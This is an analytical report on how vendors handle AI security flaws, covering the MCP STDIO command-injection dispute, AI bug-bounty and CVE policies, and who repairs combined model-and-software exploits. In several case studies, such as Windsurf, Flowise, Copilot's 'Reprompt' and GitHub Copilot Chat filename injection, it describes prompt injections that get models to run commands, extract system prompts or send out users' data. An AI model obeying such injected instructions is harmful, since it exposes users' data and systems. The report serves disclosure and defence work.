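The Windsurf record names the affected product only in its description. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026), a copy of the record, shows that MITRE assigned the ID and entered "n/a" for both vendor and product, so a company that searches records by product could miss it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) gives a severity of 8.0 out of 10 and the label CWE-77, command injection, which describes the end of the attack but not the permission that made it possible.

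### Who should check the command?

VentureBeat found that Anthropic's only explicit word on the record was "expected", and Anthropic didn't respond to its request for comment. According to flyingpenguin, OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how STDIO servers work and that "this design does represent a secure default". Nine days after OX's first contact, Anthropic updated MCP's security policy to recommend caution with STDIO adapters, the components that connect an application to local servers. OX's researchers said the update "didn't fix anything".

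In a summary of their security policy, the Model Context Protocol maintainers write that the SDK doesn't protect a client and a local server from each other. A malicious server can already run any code once someone starts it, and a malicious client already controls the server it started. They add that STDIO "is not a sandbox" (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), and that anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges is responsible for enforcing the isolation.

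This doesn't quite answer OX. In most of the attacks OX describes, neither the client nor the intended server is malicious. The client is an application whose developer let an outsider choose the command.

VentureBeat sets out a stronger version of Anthropic's argument, in which anyone who can write to the settings file has, by definition, authority to run programs on that computer. This is true of a programmer who sets up their own laptop, but not of Windsurf, where a stranger's web page could get the model to write to the file, or of a hosted service whose customers may add tools but have no right to run commands on the company's machines. Even so, in both cases the product's developer, not Anthropic, gave someone else control of the setting.

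OX calls Anthropic's position "fault-diversion" because it moves a difficult security task onto developers who may not realise they have it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes the researchers saying that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't be expected to find and fix the flaw independently. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that a failure repeated across so many independent products stops being a developer's mistake. The repetition is good evidence that the SDK makes the mistake easy, but careful developers may still be able to avoid it.

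The makers of software between MCP and the finished applications also declined responsibility. LangChain, whose adapters connect agents to MCP servers, told OX that application authors must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP said that starting a program was by design, "per the MCP specification". Anthropic expects downstream developers to deal with the problem, while FastMCP, one of those developers, cites the upstream design to justify its behaviour. OX's list of rejected reports also includes NVIDIA's agent toolkit. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should be assigned to frameworks and applications, but a framework's maker can leave a problem to downstream developers just as a model's maker can.

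Model Context Protocol (MCP) contributors have acknowledged part of OX's case. In a proposal on installing local servers, they wrote that the existing specification did not address the security of "one-click" setup, in which a client can run a command without the user reviewing it or consenting. Cantina, a security firm, notes that the project's guidance treats local setup as a risk of arbitrary code execution and calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. The project recognises the danger but mostly relies on advice to control it.

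### Is there a secure way to use STDIO?

Under the CVE rules, each unsafe product gets its own ID if developers can use the shared design securely, and the design gets a single ID if they can't.

Most products can clearly use the protocol securely, as OX's own example of intended use demonstrates. If a developer writes the lookup tool's program name and options into the assistant's code, a customer cannot change them. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports that GitHub's own installation was an exception in OX's tests, and cites this as proof that developers can control what gets installed.

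Fault is harder to assign for agent builders such as Flowise, because customers use them partly to add their own servers. Flowise's developers had recognised the risk, so they accepted only certain programs and removed special characters from the input. OX got past these checks in one step by giving an approved program an option that made it run something else. flyingpenguin considers this the most important case because Flowise had done what Anthropic asks of developers and was still vulnerable.

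However, the Flowise case shows only that checking a program's name is not enough when an attacker can choose its options. Flowise could have offered a catalogue in which both the program and its options were fixed, or run each customer's servers in a separate sandbox. Several makers told OX that they rely on sandboxes. OX agreed that these keep an attacker away from other users' data, but pointed out that the attacker could still steal computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency. A sandbox costs more to run and a catalogue gives customers less choice, but an agent builder would still be useful with either.

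Separate IDs therefore seem right. The answer would change if the SDK ran an attacker's command even when the developer had fixed the setting, or if no useful product could avoid letting strangers choose the program, but OX reports neither case.

Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* quotes the rule that products with the same vulnerable code share one ID, so the number of IDs depends on where the fault lies. Many of these products call the same launch function. If that function is the vulnerable code, OX's 12 IDs should have been one. If the vulnerable code is the part of each product that passes untrusted input to the function, the products need separate IDs. The second interpretation is more convincing because the function is safe when the program and its options are fixed.

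OX might do better to argue that MCP has an insecure default. CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities if they are surprising or poorly documented. The argument is strongest for the period before January 2026, when the warning about STDIO adapters was added to the security policy. But the developer has to supply the command, so the SDK has no default one, and it is debatable whether the absence of a filter counts as a default setting.

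CNAs also haven't given every unsafe product its own ID, since OX's advisory lists none for LangFlow or Letta AI. OX found 915 copies of LangFlow, an IBM-owned agent builder, on the public internet, though its makers designed it for local use.

### One upstream change or many downstream repairs?

Naming the products in CVE Records doesn't settle where a repair would be cheapest. In Windsurf's case, the cheapest-prevention test points to the product's maker, which could have stopped the attack by asking for approval, as its competitors did. For the other products, the answer depends on how much an upstream change would achieve and what it would break.

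Downstream repairs are slow and uneven. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January and says it got a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March, 66 days later. Upsonic's warning leaves users to protect themselves. A company that updates LiteLLM can still make the same mistake in the next client it builds.

Large organisations repeat each other's mistakes too. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports the researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's account of server-side request forgery, a different flaw that lets an attacker make a server contact addresses the attacker can't reach directly. Google, JPMorgan, the software company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city each had to fix it in their own MCP servers. This makes it harder to blame the pattern on inexperienced developers.

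Upstream, there are official SDKs in ten programming languages. The project already has a procedure for problems that they share, in which the maintainers who receive a report check the other SDKs and try to release fixes together. OX says an upstream change would protect every product instantly. That is too optimistic, because each product's developer would still have to adopt the new SDK and users would have to update the product. OX's four proposals would also differ in what they stopped and what they broke:

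| Proposed change | What it would stop | What it would break or miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block risky programs by default | Direct use of command shells and deletion tools | Servers that start through a shell would fail, and attackers could still misuse permitted programs |
| Start only programs on a list declared in advance | Commands that an outsider invents while the product is running | Users couldn't freely add servers, and an agent that could edit the list could still add one |
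| Require developers to switch on a "dangerous mode" | Accidental use of unrestricted commands | Existing products would need changes, and those that switched it on would be as exposed as before |
| Make marketplaces verify servers and their developers | Some malicious servers that users might install | Small developers would have more work, and commands from other sources would be unaffected |

OX uses the Flowise bypass to show that developers can't filter commands reliably, but a filter in the SDK would have the same weakness if it checked only program names. Many legitimate servers run through general-purpose programs such as Python, which can do almost anything with the right options. The maintainers couldn't block those programs without disabling much of what people use STDIO for. VentureBeat makes a similar point in Anthropic's favor, that restricting the launch step would either break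 STDIO's main function or move the attack into the program it launches.

The SDK has no way to determine whether a program name came from the developer's code or from a stranger, so dangerous mode, though it seems like the easiest option, would have to be required for every program outside a preset list. OX's own sample code turns the mode on for a fixed, harmless program. If thousands of safe products had to do the same, developers would probably start turning it on without thinking.

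A declared list is more promising because it can specify in advance both the program and its options. The maintainers could add it as a second way to start servers without breaking anything, but only developers who chose it would benefit. Making it the default would protect many more people but would break products that build commands while they run. A default also answers the objection that a universal standard shouldn't restrict what developers can do, since a developer who needed unrestricted commands could still ask for them.

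MCP's maintainers have since shown they are willing to make disruptive changes. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) describes a 28 July revision that removed some risky features and required a newer standard for authorising access. None of the changes it describes limits which programs STDIO can start. The article also reports that Akamai, an internet company, thinks the revision gives developers more responsibility for security.

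Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, likewise argues that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. He reports that the project's four top-tier SDKs supported the new version by the end of the first day, which suggests that an upstream change to STDIO could reach developers quickly. But the project has also adopted a 12-month deprecation policy, so if the maintainers decided to retire unrestricted commands, products could presumably keep using them for another year.

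## Which reports do vendors accept, and which do they turn away?

A researcher who finds a combined exploit usually reports it to a vendor, and the vendor's policy largely determines whether anyone investigates. Many vendors have a security team for software flaws, but have a separate channel, or none, for problems with a model's behaviour. A combined exploit involves both, so the vendor may have to decide where the report belongs before anyone has found the cause.

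### What 264 vendors say they accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the reporting policies of 264 AI vendors. They drew their sample from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products in nine categories. The sample includes model providers, makers of AI applications and platforms for building AI, but not companies that only put a chatbot on their website, such as the retailer in the support assistant example.

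To find each vendor's policy, the researchers checked bug bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list a security contact, and search engines. Of the 264 vendors, 40% pay for reports, 16% accept them without paying, and 8% give only a contact address. The researchers found no channel for the remaining 96 vendors (36%). They may have missed a few, but an outsider with a flaw to report would probably miss those too.

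Only 48 vendors (18%) mention AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages. Two of them coded the same 100 passages independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82), and one then coded the rest. They extracted 140 mentions of particular kinds of flaw and counted how many accepted reports of that kind and how many excluded them. These are some of the results:

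| Kind of report | Mentions that accept it | Mentions that exclude it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data or actions | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues also report 17% for hallucination, apparently because they divided the one acceptance by the six exclusions instead of by all seven mentions.

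The percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of mentions, not of vendors. Ten acceptances of prompt injection can come from at most ten vendors, about 4% of the sample. There are also so few mentions that one more company accepting jailbreaks would raise the jailbreak acceptance rate by several percentage points.

When vendors describe a flaw by the security goal it violates, such as keeping data private, they accept it in 29 of 32 mentions (91%). They are much less consistent when they name an attack or a kind of bad output. This overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure. A researcher with a combined exploit may therefore do better to report that one customer can read another's record than to report a prompt injection, even though both descriptions are accurate.

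In explaining why they exclude AI reports, eight vendors said they wanted a clearer security impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five mentioned results that nobody could reproduce consistently, and four considered the risk low. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't directly fix the problem, although that reason is central to NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models.

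### Three kinds of vendor

Piao and colleagues sort all 264 vendors into three profiles:

| Profile | Vendors | What they do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | Explain how to report AI flaws, and often which ones they want | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | Accept security reports without mentioning AI in their own policies | Cursor, Samsung, Zoom |
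| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | Have no channel (96 vendors) or explicitly reject AI reports (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

Nine of the 46 proactive vendors, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, describe in some detail what they accept. Another 29 mostly add AI products or attacks to an existing list. The other eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send AI issues to a separate channel that doesn't pay. The counts are slightly inconsistent, since the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that reject AI reports make 53 that mention AI, not 48.

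A vendor may accept a report about an AI vulnerability even if its policy doesn't mention AI. Cursor's policy doesn't, but the company has patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection. Without a stated policy on AI, though, researchers can't know before they do the work whether the vendor will accept their report.

Most policies that mention AI are recent. The earliest the researchers found was Tripadvisor's, which mentioned AI in 2018 only to exclude it. The researchers date Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to 2020, but that is probably wrong, because Willison didn't coin the term until two years later. Vendors made about 70% of the recorded changes in 2023 and 2024, and were still revising their policies when the study ended in August 2025.

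### When a prompt injection counts as a security flaw

Microsoft has the most explicit test among the large vendors. Its severity criteria for AI systems give the example of a model that wrongly ranks text from an untrusted source above the system prompt. Microsoft, unlike NVIDIA, will therefore treat the model's mistake as part of a vulnerability, but the mistake must lead to a specific security impact. If an attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, Microsoft rates the flaw critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and important if the victim has to click something. EchoLeak, which only required the victim to use Copilot normally, got a critical rating.

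Microsoft (2025) says there is a risk of indirect injection whenever an attacker controls part of what a language model reads. Nearly every useful assistant has this risk, so vendors can't tell a flawed product from a sound one by whether injection is possible. They can avoid this problem by judging a report on the effects of the injection it describes.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* excludes injections whose security impact is limited to the attacker. It pays between $100 and $30,000, depending on how Microsoft classifies the flaw. A critical case of "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection, earns up to $8,000, while critical code injection earns up to $30,000. A report that fits several categories gets the highest award, so a researcher with a combined exploit has good reason to emphasise the software's part in it.

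Google also looks for attacks that harm a victim. In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn announced a reward programme specifically for AI products in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. Qualifying attacks include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and an injection that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. SecurityWeek reported rewards of up to $20,000 for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Bonuses can raise the reward for one report to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

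Piao and colleagues quote Google as saying that it turns away jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and a complete fix may be infeasible. The second reason applies equally to prompt injection, yet Google pays for reports of injections that harm somebody else. Google therefore seems to care more about whether there is a victim than about whether it can fully repair the model.

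Anthropic separates reports about its software from reports about its model's responses. Its public security bounty, under the policy of May 2026, covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code". Anthropic tells researchers to send jailbreaks, hallucinations and other issues with the model's responses to a separate email address. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection, so an injection presumably counts if it gets past a control in Anthropic's software. For example, Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass the step where Claude Code, its coding agent, asks the user to approve commands, although it warns that many will duplicate a problem it is already fixing.

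Users can turn on a mode that lets Claude Code edit every file in the current folder without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic says whoever enabled the mode is responsible for this. This position resembles the CVE rule that a well-documented change by an authorised user is not a vulnerability.

Anthropic has also paid for some safety reports. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for jailbreaks that got past new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its later channel for Fable 5 accepts jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. None of these programmes was designed for reports of failures such as a support assistant showing a customer the wrong order history.

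### OpenAI's policy on CVE IDs

A vendor can accept and repair a flaw without publishing a record of it. OpenAI (2025) says it will assign a CVE ID to a flaw that an outsider reports in its products only if the flaw is technical and could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, data or distributed software. It excludes problems of model behaviour or content, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and asks people to report these through other channels.

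OpenAI's policy doesn't list prompt injection as either accepted or excluded. An injection that steals a user's data harms confidentiality, which should bring it within the policy, but it works by changing the model's behaviour, which OpenAI excludes. A researcher's best argument for acceptance is probably evidence of the stolen data.

Even then, there may be no public record. OpenAI generally assigns CVE IDs for software it distributes and generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its own servers. The word "generally" allows exceptions, so OpenAI can still comply with the CVE rule against refusing an ID just because a product runs in the cloud. In practice, a flaw in an app that customers install is much more likely to get an ID than the same flaw in a hosted assistant.

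OpenAI also rules out IDs for misconfigurations. This could matter for variant B, because a vendor could call the assistant's broad permission a misconfiguration instead of an insecure default.

### John Russell's four reports on Copilot

In January 2026, cybersecurity engineer John Russell published four findings about Microsoft Copilot that Microsoft had declined to treat as vulnerabilities. According to TecnetOne, an IT company, he used direct and indirect prompt injection to reveal Copilot's system prompt. He also got a forbidden type of file past the upload filter by encoding it as text, and ran commands inside the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses.

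Russell argued that these were validation failures in Microsoft's product. His main evidence was that Anthropic's Claude refused the same inputs, so Microsoft couldn't blame a limitation that all language models share. Microsoft replied that nothing had crossed a security boundary. The effects stayed within the user's own session, and Russell hadn't gained extra privileges or access to anyone else's data.

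Both could be right, because they were answering different questions. Russell's comparison suggests that Microsoft could have made Copilot refuse these inputs, but it doesn't show that accepting them harmed anyone. It also can't show whether the model or the software around it made the difference, because Russell compared two whole products. The security blog HackingPassion reports that Microsoft turned on Claude models by default for most business users of Copilot on 7 January, which makes "Copilot" and "Claude" even harder to compare.

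Microsoft did at least follow its published criteria, under which extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. OWASP agrees that a leaked system prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself, but considers the leak a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or enforces a security rule. Microsoft's exclusion has no such exception, so a researcher who found a password in a system prompt would have to report the exposed password as a separate problem.

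Running commands in an isolated environment is similar. Copilot runs code there so that the code can't reach anything important, and Russell would have had a much stronger case if he had escaped the environment.

At about the same time, Microsoft fixed a Copilot injection that did have a victim. Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack that hid instructions in a link and took over the victim's existing Copilot session. According to HackingPassion, the attack could expose the victim's location, conversation history and recently opened files, among other things. Reprompt and two of Russell's findings all relied on Copilot following instructions it should have ignored, and Microsoft fixed the one that let a stranger steal a user's data.

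### Tenable's report on GitHub Copilot Chat

Vendors don't always accept a report that shows an effect on someone other than the attacker. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that an attacker could hide instructions in the name of a file in a programming project. Copilot Chat, an assistant in the code editor Visual Studio Code, included file names in its prompt. When the user asked it anything, it could follow the hidden instructions, run a program from the project and send data from the user's computer to the attacker. The attack didn't work every time, and some steps needed the user's approval.

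The security firm Tenable pointed out that an attacker could put the file in a public project before the victim downloaded it. It also argued that people working with an agent may approve actions quickly without fully understanding them, and that it is ordinary for an assistant to suggest running a setup program.

Microsoft decided this was not a security vulnerability. It said the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, an editor feature that lets users restrict what can run in a folder they don't trust. The argument has some force, because a programmer who trusts a malicious project may well run its code without any help from an assistant.

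However, the attack seems to meet Microsoft's test for an important vulnerability, since an outsider gets a user's data after the user takes some action. Tenable rated it medium. Microsoft must therefore have also considered whether the victim had already accepted the risk. The makers of coding tools that ask before changing MCP settings gave OX Security much the same answer.

Microsoft's answer is weaker if users don't understand what they are accepting. Someone may trust a project enough to read and edit it without expecting a file name to act as a command. Workspace Trust also covers a whole folder, which may contain work by many strangers. A careful user can use the setting to avoid the attack, but it doesn't help the assistant distinguish the user's instructions from those of whoever named the file.

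It took Tenable 86 days to get a decision:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Tenable asks GitHub for a contact |
| 15 July | GitHub says it takes reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable says it cannot use |
| 6 August | Tenable sees that Copilot Chat is now open source and that its security file directs reports to Microsoft, and submits the finding there |
| 10 September | Tenable sends a video, having noticed Microsoft's August requests for evidence only on 4 September |
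| 3 October | Microsoft says it is not a vulnerability |
| 22 October | Microsoft says it is sharing Tenable's data with its engineers |

Tenable spent the first four weeks finding somewhere to send the report, even though Microsoft owns GitHub. It had tested the assistant with Claude Sonnet 4, a model made by a third company, Anthropic, but its timeline lists no contact with Anthropic. According to Tenable's advisory, there will be no fix.

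### Variants B and C under these policies

Suppose first that one vendor built and hosts the entire support assistant. In both variants the attack exposes another customer's record without that customer doing anything, so reports of them would probably fare as follows:

| Policy | Variant B: assistant may read every account | Variant C: promised check is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's severity criteria | Accepted, probably as critical | Accepted, probably as critical |
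| Google's AI reward programme | Accepted as theft of sensitive data | Accepted as theft of sensitive data |
| Anthropic's security bounty | Unclear, because no code is faulty | Accepted, because the missing check is in the code |
| OpenAI's CVE policy | Generally no ID, because the flaw is on OpenAI's servers | Generally no ID, unless customers install the lookup tool themselves |

Microsoft and Google can accept either report without first deciding which part was at fault. This is an advantage because the researcher sees the same message and the same leaked record in both variants. If a programme covers only code, the researcher has to work out which part was at fault, which an outsider often can't do. Anthropic does let researchers combine several flaws in one report when they need to show the impact, which should help with variant C.

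The outcome is much less certain when different companies supply the parts. A researcher who finds the leak on the retailer's website may not know who built the assistant, whose model it uses or that a separate supplier wrote the lookup tool. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of model providers have a policy that covers AI, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. The researcher is therefore more likely to find clear instructions at the model provider, but that company can't narrow the assistant's permissions or add the missing check.

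Some providers' written rules exclude some of these reports. For a live hacking event in February and March 2026, Microsoft excluded flaws in "a user-created agent that has an insecure design or implementation". That describes variant B well if the application developer built the assistant with Microsoft's tools. Microsoft can reasonably decline to pay for other people's mistakes, but a researcher whose report is turned away for this reason still has to find the developer.

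In variant C, the tool's supplier should accept the report and would have the first chance to assign the CVE ID. Someone has to tell the supplier first, and the application developer is probably the only party that knows about both the leak and the tool.

### Refused by both teams

Suppose the researcher sends variant B to the model provider anyway. The security team finds no faulty code and no breach of the provider's systems. The model followed an instruction it should have ignored, so the team calls this model behaviour and refers the researcher to the safety team. The safety team looks for forbidden content, such as help with weapons, and finds only an order history. The record leaked because someone else's application gave the model too much access, so the safety team calls it a software matter. Both teams could be applying their policies correctly when they turn the report away.

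A report could fall between two teams under Anthropic's published rules, because the security bounty excludes issues with the model's responses and the safety bounties have paid for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's CVE policy similarly excludes model behaviour. Microsoft's security team rejected both Russell's and Tenable's reports because it saw no breach of a security boundary, and neither account mentions a safety team, so neither dispute is an example of this. Vendors don't publish the reports they refuse, so how often a report falls between two teams is unknown.

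Google has done the most to stop researchers losing out when they choose the wrong category for a report. It used to handle AI issues under a programme for abuse risks, and its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguished these from security vulnerabilities on the grounds that abuse risks are often inherent to a product's features. The AI programme now covers both kinds, and SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that a single panel will review all rewards and pay the highest amount available under either reward table. But the panel judges only Google's own products, and jailbreaks remain outside the programme.

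Microsoft takes both kinds of report through a single portal, where researchers can mark a content issue as "AI derived harm". Any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on Microsoft's online services can now earn a reward, even if another company owns the code, and Microsoft promises to do whatever it takes to fix it. In Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), Tom Gallagher, who leads engineering at its security response centre, wrote that vulnerabilities often emerge "at the seams where components interact". According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the policy has led to more than 300 additional reports and over $800,000 in awards. Those awards make up about 4% of the more than $20 million Microsoft paid out over the year.

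Microsoft's promise about critical flaws in other companies' code probably covers an exploit that starts with a weakness in OpenAI's model and ends with a stranger reading a Copilot user's email. The Copilot rules tell researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but this report should still go to Microsoft because the exploit harms Microsoft's own service. If the victim has to click a link, Microsoft would normally rate the flaw "important" rather than "critical", so the promise would not apply.

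None of the four companies promises to take charge of a flaw in an independent developer's product. Anthropic comes closest. It may share a report with a third party and pay $100 if its coordination leads that party to fix the flaw, and it doesn't stop researchers from reporting similar problems elsewhere. Piao and colleagues recommend that application developers either forward relevant reports to their model provider or disclose which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. Reports about variant B would more often need to go from the provider to the developer, but providers may not know what their customers have built.

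## How does the assignment of fault decide who makes the repair?

Usually the company that accepts the blame for a flaw also repairs it, so blaming the wrong company can put the repair in the wrong place. For example, in variant C of the support assistant, the lookup tool never makes the promised comparison of the two customers' names. Three companies could each change something that would make the attack harder or impossible, and the retailer could work around the flaw.

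| Who takes the blame | Likely repair | Who benefits | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains the model to resist the attack, or adds a filter | Every application that uses the updated model | The same records, whenever an injection still works |
| Tool's supplier | Adds the missing comparison | Every application that installs the new version | Other tools that lack a check of their own |
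| Application developer | Takes the tool out of the model's reach | Customers of this assistant | Other applications that use the same tool |
| Nobody | The retailer restricts or supervises the assistant | Customers of this retailer | Everyone else |

### If the model takes the blame

Suppose a researcher reports the leak to the model provider, which agrees that its model should have ignored the message. The provider then trains the model on that message and many variations, or trains a filter to recognise them. Customers of the hosted model, including those whose assistants use different tools, get the improvement without doing anything. The protection is partial, though, because a persistent attacker will probably still get through sometimes.

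The tool's supplier may never hear about the missing check. The provider knows that its model followed a bad instruction, but it may not know which company wrote the tool that returned the record. Once the attack stops working, other researchers will also have more trouble finding the gap. The gap is still there, so the leak could return if the application developer switched to a cheaper model.

The retailer would have trouble confirming the repair. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, point out that users of a hosted model can't see its version, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the provider has fixed it. If the old message no longer works, the provider may have retrained the model, or a filter may now recognise that one wording. The service may also have passed the request to a different model, as Anthropic's does with some blocked requests.

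It could also be luck. If the attack used to work 2% of the time, it would still fail 149 times in a row against an unchanged model about 5% of the time (0.98^149 ≈ 0.05). The retailer would therefore need about 149 consecutive failures to be reasonably sure that anything had changed. It would need about 3,000 to be equally sure that the success rate was below 0.1%, and even then the result would apply only to the wordings it tried.

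Cattell and Ghosh warn that even a provider's real repair may not last, because a later model can bring the flaw back. They recommend keeping the examples that demonstrated the flaw and periodically retesting with them. An application developer could do this itself if the researcher or the provider shared the attack. A developer that runs downloaded weights can more easily tell which version it has, but it has to install the improved one itself.

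### If the tool or the application takes the blame

The tool's supplier can make a repair that is much easier to check. The application developer installs the new version and sends the tool a request in which the two names differ. The tool should reject it every time, whichever model the assistant uses. This test works even if the supplier hosts the tool and publishes no version number. The tool accepts calls only from the assistant, so the retailer can't run the test and has to ask the developer for the result.

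The supplier can warn every developer that uses its tool, either directly or through a CVE Record. Retailers may miss the warning because they don't know that their assistant contains the tool.

If the application developer is assigned the fault, it can't rewrite the supplier's code, but it can stop relying on it. For example, ordinary code could fetch the sender's record before the model reads the message, and the model would have no access to the tool. Injected text could then no longer affect which record is fetched. The assistant would be somewhat less useful, since the model couldn't look up an older order that turned out to matter halfway through a conversation.

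The developer would probably tell only its own clients about this change, if it told anyone, so other developers who use the tool wouldn't hear about it. The retailer should confirm the repair by asking for a log of which records the assistant opened. A refusal in the chat window is weaker evidence, because the model might still comply with the same request later.

### If nobody takes the blame

All three companies might decline to make the repair. The provider could call injection a known limitation, the supplier could point out that outsiders can't reach its tool directly, and the developer could say it relied on the supplier's documentation. The supplier's excuse is poor, since it broke a promise, but there may be nobody who can overrule it.

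The retailer would then have to compensate by having staff approve replies, disconnecting the order history or watching the logs for suspicious lookups. It can test these measures itself, but it may learn about the flaw only when a customer complains, because a company that denies having a flaw has little reason to announce one. Microsoft left users of Copilot Chat in a similar position when it rejected Tenable's report about file names.

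### What a CVE Record sets in motion

Many organisations learn about flaws from scanners, which list the software on their computers and compare it with published CVE Records. A match produces an alert, and someone must decide how quickly to act.

For American federal agencies, that decision comes with deadlines. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026), issued on 10 June 2026, requires civilian agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. An agency considers four things: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether CISA lists the flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. Smith (2026), in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*, reports that agencies have three days to fix flaws that are bad on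 all four counts.

The directive also affects companies that sell to the government. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, responded by making its new rules on detecting and reporting vulnerabilities mandatory by 7 December 2026. The directive doesn't apply to contractors, according to the legal alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or operate their systems. A supplier's next contract could therefore include a repair deadline.

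AI software enters this process when it has a CVE ID. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists nine flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between 17 and 21 August, including one in Ray and one in MLflow, which developers use to run and manage AI systems. SecurityWeek reports that agencies must monitor the catalogue for new entries. If every company denies that variant C is its vulnerability, there may be no CVE ID, scanner alert or catalogue entry, even if attackers are already stealing records.

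A missing record isn't always a serious loss. At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of Tenable said that a record establishes that a vulnerability exists but not whether an organisation should fix it first. If only one retailer uses the assistant and the developer has already repaired it, a record probably wouldn't change what anyone does. The loss is much greater when many developers use the same faulty tool.

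### When the record names only one part

A record that names only the lookup tool could make variant C look less urgent than it is. Anyone who can write to the assistant can reach the tool through the model, but because the tool accepts calls only from the assistant, an agency using it might conclude that it isn't exposed to the public. The agency might then defer a repair that it should make soon, though the three-day deadline wouldn't apply either way, because the attacker gets records rather than full control.

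If the record named only the assistant, other developers who use the tool wouldn't get an alert. If it named only a hosted model, a scanner would find no match on the retailer's computers, and the retailer would have no new version to install.

Saeed Abbasi's talk at the July forum addressed this sort of gap. He said that information about a single vulnerability may not be enough to understand an attack path, and that a flaw can matter more when combined with other flaws or with conditions in the surrounding environment. In variant C, the important condition is that a model reads strangers' messages and can call the tool. The record's description could include this in one sentence, but a scanner that matches only names and versions would ignore it.

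Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described a more basic problem, that many scanners can't reliably connect an upstream flaw to the products that contain it. Inconsistent component names and incomplete identifiers cause false alarms that people have to check by hand. Olandt suggested that product makers list their components by package URL, a standard identifier that shows where software came from. This would help retailers find out whether their assistant includes the lookup tool. It would help less with a hosted model, because retailers don't install it as a package.

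### Getting the report to the right owner

Even within one company, it can be hard to find the team that should make a repair. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA told the forum that this gets harder as the number of reports rises. Participants in the forum's survey also mentioned disputes between vendors over scope, and repair deadlines that had already passed.

Daniel Larson of CISA explained that when nobody is clearly responsible, a CNA of last resort may have to decide with incomplete technical information. It depends on suppliers to explain how their products work, and overloaded suppliers may not answer in time. In difficult cases, several such CNAs may have to agree on who assigns the CVE ID, and they may transfer the record if the responsible owner is identified later.

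Being able to transfer a record helps with combined exploits because the first assignment doesn't have to be final. A record for variant C could start with the assistant, where the leak appeared, and move to the tool's supplier once someone found the missing check. But anyone who had acted on the first version would need to hear about the change. The developer's other clients might have stopped using a sound assistant, while other users of the tool did nothing.

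Chris Nims of Capital One argued against waiting for a verdict because engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes, although people still reviewed them. Flaws like variant C may be harder to fix than most, since the AI tools that Ma and colleagues tested repaired flaws involving a model's tool calls in only 10% of attempts.

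Still, the supplier in variant C has to add only one comparison, so it could finish before the companies agreed on whose fault the leak was. This wouldn't work as well for the other repairs. Retraining a model takes time and may make it refuse harmless requests more often, while separating permissions removes a feature that customers use. Companies will want good evidence that they are responsible before they make either of those repairs.

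### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

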